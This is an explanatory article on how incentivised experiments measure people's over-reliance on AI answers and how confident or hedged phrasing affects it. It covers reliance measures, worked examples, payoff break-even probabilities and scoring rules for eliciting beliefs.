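# Measuring over-reliance on AI answers with incentivised games, and the effect of confident phrasing

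## What reliance, over-reliance and confident phrasing mean

Over-reliance on AI usually means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Suppose a person who knows little about the Pacific asks a chatbot for the capital of Vanuatu, and it replies, "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". The capital is Port Vila. The person can accept the answer or look it up, but the reply contains no evidence, so they have little to judge it by except their general opinion of chatbots and the words "I'm sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly put people in this position with a trivia game about capital cities. The game is incentivised, which means that points or money depend on whether the participant's choices turn out right.

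Outside games, the same mistake can have serious consequences. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases made up by a language model, the kind of text-generating system behind a chatbot. They acknowledge that the documented harms are often isolated cases, and attribute this partly to a lack of valid ways to measure over-reliance on language models. They may be right, but the lack of measurement doesn't show whether the problem is large or small, so the definitions need some care.

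### Reliance and trust

Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the AI's answer, while trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the system will help in a situation where it might not. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) takes this distinction from earlier work on automation and uses it to explain why two experiments on trust seem to disagree. Lai and Tan counted how often people accepted a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that highlighted text and examples raised "trust". Cheng and colleagues surveyed people about an admissions algorithm, and found that explaining the algorithm left "trust" unchanged. The first experiment measured reliance, whereas the second measured the attitude people reported.

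A questionnaire cannot replace observing what people choose, because their choice depends on their workload, their confidence in their own judgment and the risk of the task as well as their attitude. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who were openly sceptical of AI, citing its invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

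*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares how much students said they would rely on an AI assistant with how much they did. The students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant built on a language model. For 37 of them, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and they saw the correct answer every time. In the fifth conversation, they still adopted the assistant's answer 61% of the time. In a survey at the end, however, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group whose assistant had always been right.

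Some of that 61% reflects indecision. The fifth question was one the student had been especially unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. The survey also came after the fifth choice, so a few students may have formed a low opinion of the assistant only then. Still, someone who saw only the ratings would have predicted much less reliance than the choices show. Reliance doesn't establish trust either, since a person in a hurry may accept an answer they doubt.

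### The four outcomes

If the only things that count are whether the answer was right and whether the person accepted it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person turns it down** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Accepting the chatbot's wrong answer that Luganville is the capital of Vanuatu is over-reliance. If the chatbot had hesitantly given the correct answer, Port Vila, and the person had gone to check instead of using it, that would be under-reliance.

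Over-reliance and under-reliance trade off against each other, so neither figure means much alone. If a chatbot gets seven of ten questions right, someone who accepts every answer over-relies on the three wrong ones and never under-relies, while someone who looks everything up never over-relies but rejects all seven right answers. Neither has distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that recorded choices and could separate appropriate from inappropriate reliance. Of these, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

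The table also doesn't show what the person believed beforehand. Someone who already thought the capital was Luganville, and heard the chatbot agree, goes in the same cell as someone the chatbot talked out of the right answer. Raees and Papangelis call this way of scoring the traditional view, and their main complaint is that it cannot separate following the AI from happening to agree with it.

Over-reliance can also be defined in terms of the decision: accepting an answer is over-reliance when another choice had a higher expected payoff, given what the person could know. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) both argue for judging reliance by expected performance, not by how a single answer turned out.

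### Words that mark certainty and doubt

Linguists use the term epistemic marker for words that show how sure a speaker is. Zhou and colleagues apply it to the output of language models, with the capital of Mauritania as their example:

- A **strengthener** marks certainty: "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott."
- A **weakener**, also called a hedge, marks doubt: "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott."
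- A **plain statement** has no marker at all: "It's Nouakchott."

All three sentences give the same answer and are equally correct. A plain statement contains no marker of confidence or doubt, but people tend to take it as a sign of certainty. The boundaries between the categories are not sharp. Zhou and colleagues sorted the expressions that several models produced into 76 strengtheners, 105 weakeners and a group in between that they labelled "weakened strengtheners".

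Linguistic calibration is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. Suppose a model begins 100 answers with "I'm certain" and gets 95 right, then begins another 100 with "maybe" and gets 40 right. A listener could use the wording to judge how likely an answer is to be right. If the model got 60 right in each group, the wording would not help. The Luganville reply alone cannot show that a chatbot is badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many answers, and even a model that is right 95% of the time when it sounds certain will sometimes be wrong.

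"I'm certain" has no fixed numerical value. Whether being right 95 times in a hundred is good enough depends on what listeners take the phrase to promise, so Zhou and colleagues define the match by how users perceive the markers. Poor calibration is a fault in how the model writes, while over-reliance is something a person does. Poor calibration may cause over-reliance, but someone can over-rely on a well-calibrated model by ignoring its hedges, and a careful person can check every answer from a badly calibrated one.

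### What else makes an answer convincing

A reply that sounds certain is often also fluent and long, and may include reasons, citations or a percentage. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these features together lead people to mistake polish for reliability. Each feature can also affect people on its own. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) lists controlled studies in which explanations increased reliance without improving the joint decisions of people and AI, and others in which citations increased trust even when the cited support was weak.

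Another experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests how much features other than confident phrasing can matter. Some participants held a conversation with a language model that argued for an answer. Others saw only a line stating that the correct answer was, say, A. Participants received good advice on the first four questions and saw the right answer after each. On the fifth, the advice was wrong and contradicted a correct answer that the participant had been confident in. Participants adopted the wrong answer 67% of the time when it came in a conversation and 25% of the time when it came as a bare line. Hedging cannot explain the bare line's weaker effect, because the line was a plain statement. The conversation added arguments, length, replies to the participant's objections and quite possibly assertive wording, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference.

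Confident phrasing is also distinct from numerical confidence. A model assigns internal probabilities to its possible outputs, an interface may turn these into a displayed figure such as "92% certain", and the text of the answer may sound sure or unsure whatever the figure is. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, separated two of these cues in a fact-checking task with 208 crowdworkers. Every participant saw a percentage, which the researchers had computed from the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", while the kind of explanation beside it differed between groups. A test of phrasing should likewise change only the marker and keep the answer, its length and the reasons for it fixed. Even the Nouakchott sentences do not fully meet this standard, since adding any marker makes the sentence longer. Comparing a strengthener with a weakener of similar length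 comes closer than comparing either with a plain statement.

### From automation to language models

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on a system too much (over-reliance), and disuse is neglecting it. Automation researchers also studied automation bias, people's tendency to go along with an automated aid when they should check it.

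A second line of work concerned advice between people. In a judge-advisor study, a "judge" has to answer a question, receives a suggestion from an "advisor" and decides how much to use it. Jones and colleagues' summary of the results is that judges rely more on advisors who have been accurate and on those whose confidence better matches their accuracy. In some studies judges adjusted to an advisor's quality even when nobody told them the right answers. These results suggest that people can learn how far to trust another person's confidence, but the advisors were nearly all human, and the advice was usually a number or a choice between two options, which leaves little room for tone.

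Studies of AI advice borrowed this design and became common around 2020. Most used systems that predict a single label, such as whether a review is fake. The findings were mixed. In some studies, people avoided an algorithm's advice when following it would have benefited them, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In others, they preferred an algorithm's advice to advice from people, which is known as algorithm appreciation. Language models then introduced an adviser that can phrase the same answer in many ways.

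Over-reliance is now generally defined, in the words of Ibrahim and colleagues, as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. Warren and colleagues use nearly the same wording. The table of four outcomes doesn't cover undesirable delegation, because a decision can be the wrong one to hand over even if the system's answer is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, which happens one instance at a time, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning.

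They see three gaps in how researchers measure it. The older methods assume a single decision, but people use chatbots over many turns, and an early suggestion can shape what they ask for later. The methods also treat an answer as something to accept or reject whole, although a person may keep a chatbot's outline and discard half its facts. And they require a right answer, which a question about a career or a relationship may not have. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also criticises scoring by outcomes at all, because it cannot distinguish a person who weighed the answer before accepting it from one who accepted it blindly.

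Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's text remains in the user's final version, recording whether people check sources, and judging reliance by whether the user reached their goal. The difficulty with the last proposal is that, as they word it, someone who relies on a model and misses the goal has over-relied, even if they would have missed it without the model too. By contrast, their definition of under-reliance applies only where relying on the model would have brought success.

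A trivia question avoids the three gaps because it involves one decision about one short answer that is either right or wrong. The results therefore cover only a narrow part of what people do with chatbots. Within that part, experimenters can ask how to measure over-reliance fairly, so that a participant who made a sensible bet on a wrong answer does not score the same as one who ignored a clear warning. They can also ask whether phrasing is a cause of over-reliance, for example whether the person who accepted Luganville would have looked it up if the reply had begun "I'm not sure, maybe".

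## How experiments record whether people rely on an AI

An experimenter can observe reliance only if the participant has an alternative to accepting the AI's answer. If a chatbot says that the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville, an experiment could let the participant look it up, work the answer out, keep an answer they gave earlier or bet that the chatbot is wrong. The five designs below offer different alternatives, so accepting an answer means something slightly different in each.

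### Rely or look it up

Participants see a question and the AI's answer, then choose whether to use that answer or look up the right one, which usually takes time or loses them points. The experimenter may then tell them whether the AI was right, or withhold this so that one result doesn't affect the next choice. The capital-city game by Zhou and colleagues has this form.

The basic measure is a pair of acceptance rates:

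- acceptance rate on right answers = right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown
- acceptance rate on wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

The rate on wrong answers measures over-reliance in the outcome sense. Under-reliance is 100% minus the rate on right answers. A wide gap between the two rates suggests that the participant had some way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as the wording or a fact they happened to know.

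The participant never gives their own answer, so accepting the AI's answer doesn't prove that they relied on it, because they may have already believed it. Looking the answer up doesn't show that they disbelieved it either, since it can make sense to check an answer that is 90% likely to be right if checking costs almost nothing.

### Answer, see the advice, answer again

In the judge-advisor design with an AI as the advisor, the participant first answers the question without seeing the AI's answer. They then see the AI's answer and can keep their own or change it. They may learn the right answer at the end of the experiment, or never. Raees and Papangelis found a version of this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and note that the newer measures need a first answer.

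When the participant picks from a set of options, the simplest measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines like this:

- switch fraction = answers switched to match the AI ÷ answers that at first differed from the AI's

The denominator leaves out questions on which the participant and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, these can't reveal reliance. Raees and Papangelis instead describe the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Someone who disagreed with the AI on four questions out of ten and switched on two of them scores 50% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

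Neither version takes account of whether switching was a good idea. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore separate the disagreements in which the AI was right from those in which the participant was:

- relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

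Both scores run from 0 to 1. A person who scores 1 on both took every useful correction and resisted every harmful one. Over-reliance has a narrower meaning here than in the table of four outcomes. It covers only people who had the right answer and gave it up.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge ten true-or-false statements, see an AI's verdict on each one and then answer again. The AI is right about six statements and wrong about four. Their (invented) responses are:

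| The AI's verdict | First answer | What the person did | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept it | 3 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched to the AI's answer | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept it | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept it | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the AI's answer | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Kept it | 1 | 2 |

The measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Ana | Ben |
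|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate on right answers | 4/6 = 67% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Acceptance rate on wrong answers | 3/4 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Switch fraction | 1/4 = 25% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 1/3 = 33% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 1/1 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Number right, first and final | 4, then 5 | 8, then 8 |

Ana accepted three wrong answers from the AI, more than Ben did, so she over-relies more by that measure. But she had already given all three answers before she saw the advice. Relative self-reliance reverses the order, because Ben twice switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one and Ana never did. Her perfect score is based on a single statement, though, so it is weak evidence that she resists bad advice. Ben finished with more right answers because he knew more to begin with. The advice left his total unchanged, with two right answers gained and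 two lost, and raised Ana's by one.

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, point out that the measures therefore don't count people who abandon an answer the AI has just confirmed, though these people may strongly distrust the AI. They also note that the measures need an independent first answer, which people don't give when the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the start.

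The labels vary as much as the formulas. Raees and Papangelis show that when a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, this counts as "appropriate reliance" in the traditional scheme, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, who study how far a machine's influence dominates the person's judgment. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional scheme, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' and two used Cabitza and colleagues'. An "over-reliance" figure therefore can't be compared across papers without checking what the researchers counted.

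### Switching often and switching well

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants then saw a classifier's verdict on each review and could revise their answer. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier. In the group without highlights, relative self-reliance averaged 72% and relative AI reliance 30%. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

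The two figures together suggest that participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Relative self-reliance of 72% means that participants who were right at first switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, while those who were wrong at first switched to right advice 30% of the time. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would produce almost the same numbers. Random switching makes the two measures add up to 100%, so a total well above that is evidence that people are telling good advice from bad.

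With the highlights, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance was 69%, for a total of 108%, which suggests a modest ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), but the advice also raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points in the group with highlights, while lowering it by about 1.6 points in the group without.

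Guo and colleagues make this distinction by defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation and treating the ability to tell situations apart separately. They compare people's payoffs with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. This lets them measure separately how much people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

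### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use:

- weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a person first answers 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70, they have moved 30 of the 40 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.75. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so a high weight doesn't show whether the person was right to rely on the advice.

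*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024; last revised February 2026) used this measure in a laboratory study at the University of Osaka. In the main experiment, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each one a human had written. Ten articles were entirely human, ten were entirely from GPT-2 (an early language model), and ten began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. The title may mislead, because the students judged who wrote the text, not whether the news was true.

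After making each estimate, a student saw another estimate for ten seconds and then answered again. The estimate shown came from GPT-4 for 45 students and from a fellow participant for the other 42. Students saw their results only after all 30 rounds. The bonus depended on one answer drawn at random from a student's 60, so first answers were as likely to count as final ones and students had no reason to enter a placeholder.

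The average weight of advice was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students, although the two sources were almost equally accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate and answering "50" every time scores 0.60, GPT-4's advice averaged 0.721 and the students' 0.719. Participants' accuracy rose from about 0.70 to 0.73 with ChatGPT's advice and from 0.71 to 0.73 with the students'.

When advice is about as accurate as one's own estimate, and the two don't have identical errors, giving them roughly equal weight is close to the best policy. By that standard, the students gave ChatGPT's advice slightly too much weight, at 0.59, and each other's advice much too little. The comparison therefore fits under-reliance on other students at least as well as it fits over-reliance on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki also described the task differently to GPT-4 and to the students. Their prompt asked GPT-4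 how "real" each article was, while the students' instructions defined the quantity as the share of human-written text.

The weight on ChatGPT's advice fell from 0.59 to 0.51 when Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025. In those sessions, the weight was 0.55 for advice from linguists and 0.32 for advice from earlier students. The researchers had also moved a questionnaire to before the task, so changing opinions of AI may not be the only reason for the drop.

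Weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, which happened in 116 of the 2,610 rounds of the main experiment. When the two are close, small adjustments can produce large values. For example, moving from 50 to 60 after advice of 52 gives a weight of 5. Averages can be ambiguous too, since 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway or that half the people adopted the advice completely and the rest ignored it. Fu and Hanaki therefore modelled separately whether students used the advice at all and how far they then moved. When the advice was further from their first answer, students were more likely to use it, but those who did moved a smaller fraction of the way.

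In every version of this design, asking for a first answer may change the final one. People may stick to an answer once they have committed to it. Lu and colleagues cite research in which people advised by other humans gave too much weight to their own opinions and heavily discounted advice that was far from those opinions. The first step can also improve decisions. Fu and Hanaki cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which physicians did best when they received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis. People who ask a chatbot a question often haven't written down their own answer first, so switching rates from this design may not apply to them.

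### Accept the answer or solve it yourself

In this design, the participant sees a problem and the AI's answer together, and can either accept the answer or work out their own. They may or may not learn afterwards which answer was right. Researchers measure how often participants accept right and wrong answers, as in the look-it-up design. Unlike in that design, solving the problem takes effort and can fail, so a participant who rejects a wrong answer may still not reach a right one.

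Lu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 428 crowdworkers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative after seeing each review alongside an AI's verdict. The AI was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw another worker's verdict. This second opinion made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts, but also fewer of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. If the researchers had reported only over-reliance, second opinions would have seemed clearly beneficial.

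A participant who agrees with the AI may have read the review and reached the same conclusion, or may not have read it. Acceptance rates can't separate these cases, and the timings in this experiment make that a serious problem. The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, or at least 5,600 words in total, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would require a speed of more than 1,900 words a minute, which nobody can manage, so many of the decisions must have come from skimming the text or looking at the verdict alone.

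Some experiments hide the AI's answer until the participant asks for it, which creates a selection effect. Suppose 100 people face a question on which the AI is wrong. The 50 who know the answer don't ask, and 40 of the 50 who do ask accept the wrong answer. The acceptance rate is 80% among those who asked and 40% among everyone. Because the 80% rate covers only people who didn't know the answer, it doesn't imply that giving the AI to everybody would mislead 80% of them.

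Selection also undermines comparisons between groups. If a hesitant assistant deters all but the most uncertain users, the people who consult it are not comparable with those who consult a confident one, even if the experimenter assigned the assistants at random. In another experiment with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let some participants request second opinions. In one condition, over-reliance fell among those who made at least one request, without a matching rise in under-reliance. The researchers compared them with similar participants who never had the option, but no one can observe which of those participants would have asked. Counting everyone offered the option, whether or not they used it, avoids this problem. On that count, under-reliance tended to rise, as it had when second opinions were always shown.

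### Bet on whether the AI is right

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting study, the participant sees a question and the AI's answer and decides how much to stake on the answer being right. They then learn the result and win or lose accordingly. The natural measure is the average stake on right answers compared with the average stake on wrong ones.

The amount someone bets on an AI's answer gives more information than whether they accept it. Someone who would accept an answer worded either way might still bet eight cents after "I'm certain" and three cents after "maybe", and a record of acceptances would not show the difference. But a stake reflects both the person's belief and their attitude to risk, so a cautious person may bet little on an answer they think is right. A person who recognises the answer will bet heavily because of what they know, so agreement can still be mistaken for reliance.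 The bet also shows roughly what a person believes about the AI, but not whether they would have checked the answer before putting it in a report.

### Use a chatbot freely, with planted errors

The most realistic design gives the participant a longer task and a chatbot that the researchers have instructed to make particular mistakes. The participant can ask what they like, copy, edit, search the web or ignore the chatbot. They learn about an error only if they notice it. The usual measure is:

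- share of errors retained = planted errors in the finished work ÷ planted errors in total

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 77 participants did three kinds of task with a chatbot built on GPT-4. They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers gave the chatbot a wrong ranking, 11 errors about the article and 20 about Copenhagen, and told it to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, they measured over-reliance as the share of these errors that participants retained. For the ranking, they measured how much further participants' answers were from an expert ranking with the chatbot than without it.

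A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keypress, copy and paste. The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar sequences of actions. In 54 of the 154 groups, the level of over-reliance held up in data set aside for testing, and in 18 of those it was distinctly high or low. In the trip task, people who over-relied more pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people who over-relied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the ranking task, people who over-relied more switched between the chatbot and the form three or four times in ten seconds, while others read the chatbot's ranking once and then completed their own. In the summary task, people who over-relied less tended to start by reading the task page and to make small, precise edits later.

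Nine participants in the ranking task noticed that something was off and paused, but they checked it by asking the chatbot a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and tended to accept its ranking anyway. A record of only their final answers would not show that they had questioned the ranking.

These patterns are suggestive, but they are correlations from a small sample, and several appeared in only one task. The link between pasting and over-reliance also follows partly from how over-reliance is scored, since pasting a paragraph that contains a planted error is one way to retain the error. The score can also understate over-reliance when a participant writes a very short summary, which retains few errors even if the participant spotted none.

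The setting also pushed participants towards the chatbot. The researchers told them to use it, set time limits that made it necessary, and paid a flat $25 that they might reduce if someone didn't engage seriously. Because pay didn't depend on accuracy, this was not an incentivised game. The study can't show how often people would choose to give such tasks to a chatbot, or how carefully they would check its answers if mistakes cost them money.

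### Choosing the questions

The questions determine what knowledge participants can use to judge the AI's answer. Experimenters who want to isolate the effect of wording choose trivia that almost nobody knows. A participant with no idea about the capital of Vanuatu can't compare "Luganville" with anything they remember, so if they accept it more often after "I'm sure" than after "maybe", the wording is the likely cause. Obscure questions also reduce the problem of agreement, because few participants already have an answer that the AI's could match. But they suit the two-answer design badly, because if first answers are guesses, few will be right, and relative self-reliance will be calculated from only a few cases.

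Answerable questions let people check the AI's answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* uses three tasks chosen to allow different kinds of checking. Participants could use common sense for the survival ranking, the article for the summary and a web search for the trip. An experiment with questions like these can show whether people use the evidence they have. It is less suited to measuring the effect of phrasing, since a participant who rejects a wrong answer may be responding to the hedge, to the evidence or to both.

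Schemmer and colleagues draw a related distinction between systematic errors, which a person could learn to recognise, and random errors, which follow no detectable pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random, judging case by case doesn't help, so the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than you on average and never follow it if it is less accurate. Unknowable trivia comes close to this, except that the wording may give a clue.

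Experimenters also decide how often the AI will be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they picked reviews so that it was wrong on about half of the ones participants saw. This gave them enough wrong advice to study, but it also made copying the classifier no better than tossing a coin. Participants weren't given an accuracy figure, so they couldn't have known this in advance. A participant who accepted wrong advice therefore may not have made a bad decision. That depends on how reliable they could reasonably have expected the classifier to be, and on what they stood to gain or lose.

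## How payoffs define correct reliance

In an incentivised game, the experimenter sets the gains and losses, so anyone can calculate the probability of being correct above which an answer is worth accepting.

### The break-even probability

Suppose accepting an answer earns g points if it is right and loses l points if it is wrong, while declining earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then:

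- expected payoff of accepting = p × g − (1 − p) × l

Accepting is better than declining when this is above 0, which happens when p × (g + l) is greater than l. So the rule is:

- accept when p > l ÷ (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0 (+1/−1/0 for short), the break-even probability is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead (+1/−3/0), it is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth accepting in the first game, where accepting it gains 0.2 points on average, but not in the second, where accepting it loses 0.6.

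Some games pay a sure amount s for declining. Accepting then has to beat s instead of 0, and the rule becomes:

- accept when p > (l + s) ÷ (g + l)

With +1/−1 scoring and half a point for declining, the break-even probability is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, the same as with the triple penalty. The formula also covers games like the capital-city game by Zhou and colleagues, in which declining means looking the answer up. If looking it up always produces the right answer but deducts c points, then s is g − c, and the break-even probability is 1 − c ÷ (g + l). With +1/−1 scoring and a deduction of 0.1 points, it is 0.95. A participant who checks an answer that is 90% likely to be right is therefore playing well, though a table of the four outcomes would usually record the check as under-reliance.

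The payoff for declining can also depend on what would have happened. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to book a flight. Booking earns $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. Not booking loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and earns $0.80 if it is delayed. Booking has the higher average payoff when the chance of an on-time flight is above 1.80 ÷ 2.80, or about 64%.

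When the alternative is the participant's own answer, the size of the rewards stops mattering. Suppose the participant's answer has probability h of being right and earns or loses the same amounts as the AI's. Declining is then worth h × g − (1 − h) × l. Putting that in place of s reduces the whole rule to p > h, so the participant should go with whichever answer is more likely to be right. A bigger penalty raises the stakes without changing the best choice. (Both probabilities have to refer to cases where the two answers differ, since otherwise there is nothing to choose.)

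If a game has no penalty for wrong answers and no reward for declining, the break-even probability is 0, so the best policy is to accept every answer, even one that begins "I'm not sure, maybe". A player who does this accepts every wrong answer and so scores 100% on over-reliance in the outcome sense, despite playing perfectly. If declining pays as much as a right answer, players should never accept. Neither game can show whether people accept answers too readily, because the payoffs alone determine the best choice.

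These calculations assume that players care only about their average payoff. People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains will want a higher probability that an answer is right before accepting it. If losing a point feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, a +1/−1/0 game is effectively +1/−2/0, and the player's threshold is 0.67 instead of 0.5. That player would turn down an answer with a 60% chance of being right, which isn't obviously an error.

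### Bets

The usual even-money bet gives participants little reason to stake more on answers they find more believable. Someone who stakes x cents wins x if the answer is right and loses x if it is wrong, so:

- expected winnings = (2p − 1) × x

Expected winnings are a straight line in x, so each extra cent staked raises them if p is above 0.5 and lowers them if p is below 0.5. With a limit of 10 cents, a risk-neutral player (one who cares only about average winnings) should stake all 10 on an answer whether they think it is 60% or 90% likely to be right. If confident wording raised their belief from 60% to 90%, the bet would stay the same.

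So a person who bets three cents after "maybe" and eight after "I'm certain" is acting on more than their belief about the answer. Caution about their total wealth probably isn't the reason. In a standard model, a cautious gambler maximises the average logarithm of their money by staking a fraction 2p − 1 of everything they own, which is 20% at p = 0.6 and 80% at p = 0.9. Someone with $1,000 would stake $200 at p = 0.6, so even this gambler should bet the full 10 cents. Participants who bet in between are probably treating the game's money as a separate pot, or using the bet to express how sure they feel.

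In a betting study such as Dhuliawala and colleagues', a lower average stake after hedged answers is good evidence that wording affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how much beliefs changed.

### Paying people to state a probability

An alternative is to ask participants for the probability that the answer is right and pay them according to how accurate that probability turns out to be. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which nobody can expect to earn more by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The best known is the quadratic rule. If a participant states the probability q, and the most they can earn is 100 points, they receive:

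- 100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right
- 100 × (1 − q²) if the answer is wrong

With a true belief of p, the average payment is highest where its slope with respect to q is zero. The slope is 200 × (p − q), so the best q is p. For a participant who believes an answer is 80% likely to be right, the options look like this:

| Stated probability | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average at a true belief of 80% |
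|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A truthful probability is more useful than a bet or a single acceptance because a researcher can compare it with any break-even probability. A participant who states 0.7 should accept the answer in a +1/−1/0 game and decline it in a +1/−3/0 game.

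A known weakness of the quadratic rule is that cautious participants may state a probability closer to 0.5 than they believe, because stating 0.5 pays 75 points whatever happens, while stating 0.8 pays either 96 or 36. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) proposes paying in chances of winning a fixed prize instead, so 96 points in the table becomes a 96% chance of the prize. Since there is only one prize, participants who want the best chance of winning it should state their true belief, however they feel about risk.

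Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report the probability they believe when doing so gives them the best chance of winning a prize. They told undergraduates the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight in ten, and asked them to state the chance that it was red. The correct response was to repeat the number. The prize was $8, and every participant read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning it. About 60 participants also saw the exact chances of winning attached to each possible response, and 41.5% of their responses were wrong, compared with 21.7% among another 60 who did not see these chances.

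When the true probability was not 50%, participants who saw the chances erred by moving their response towards 50% in 28.3% of cases, compared with 5.8% for those who did not see them. Another group was not shown the chances at first but learned after each round what their responses had earned. Their error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

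The table suggests why. Stating 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises the chance of winning if the less likely urn comes up from 36% to 51%. The small loss can seem worth accepting. One participant explained that staying near 50–50 gave a 75% chance of the prize regardless of the urn. When Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each response, the pull towards the middle disappeared. The error rate was 32.5%, compared with 41.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, confirmed the centre bias by reanalysing the original data, so it checks the analysis but not whether a new sample would behave the same way.

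The bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition with and without showing participants the detailed chances. Men were more overconfident than women when the chances were hidden, as in the original, but the gap vanished when they were shown. An experiment on confident phrasing could miss a real effect in the same way. If "I'm certain" raises a participant's belief to 90% and "maybe" leaves it at 55%, a pull towards 50% will lower the 90% much more than the 55%, so the measured difference will be too small.

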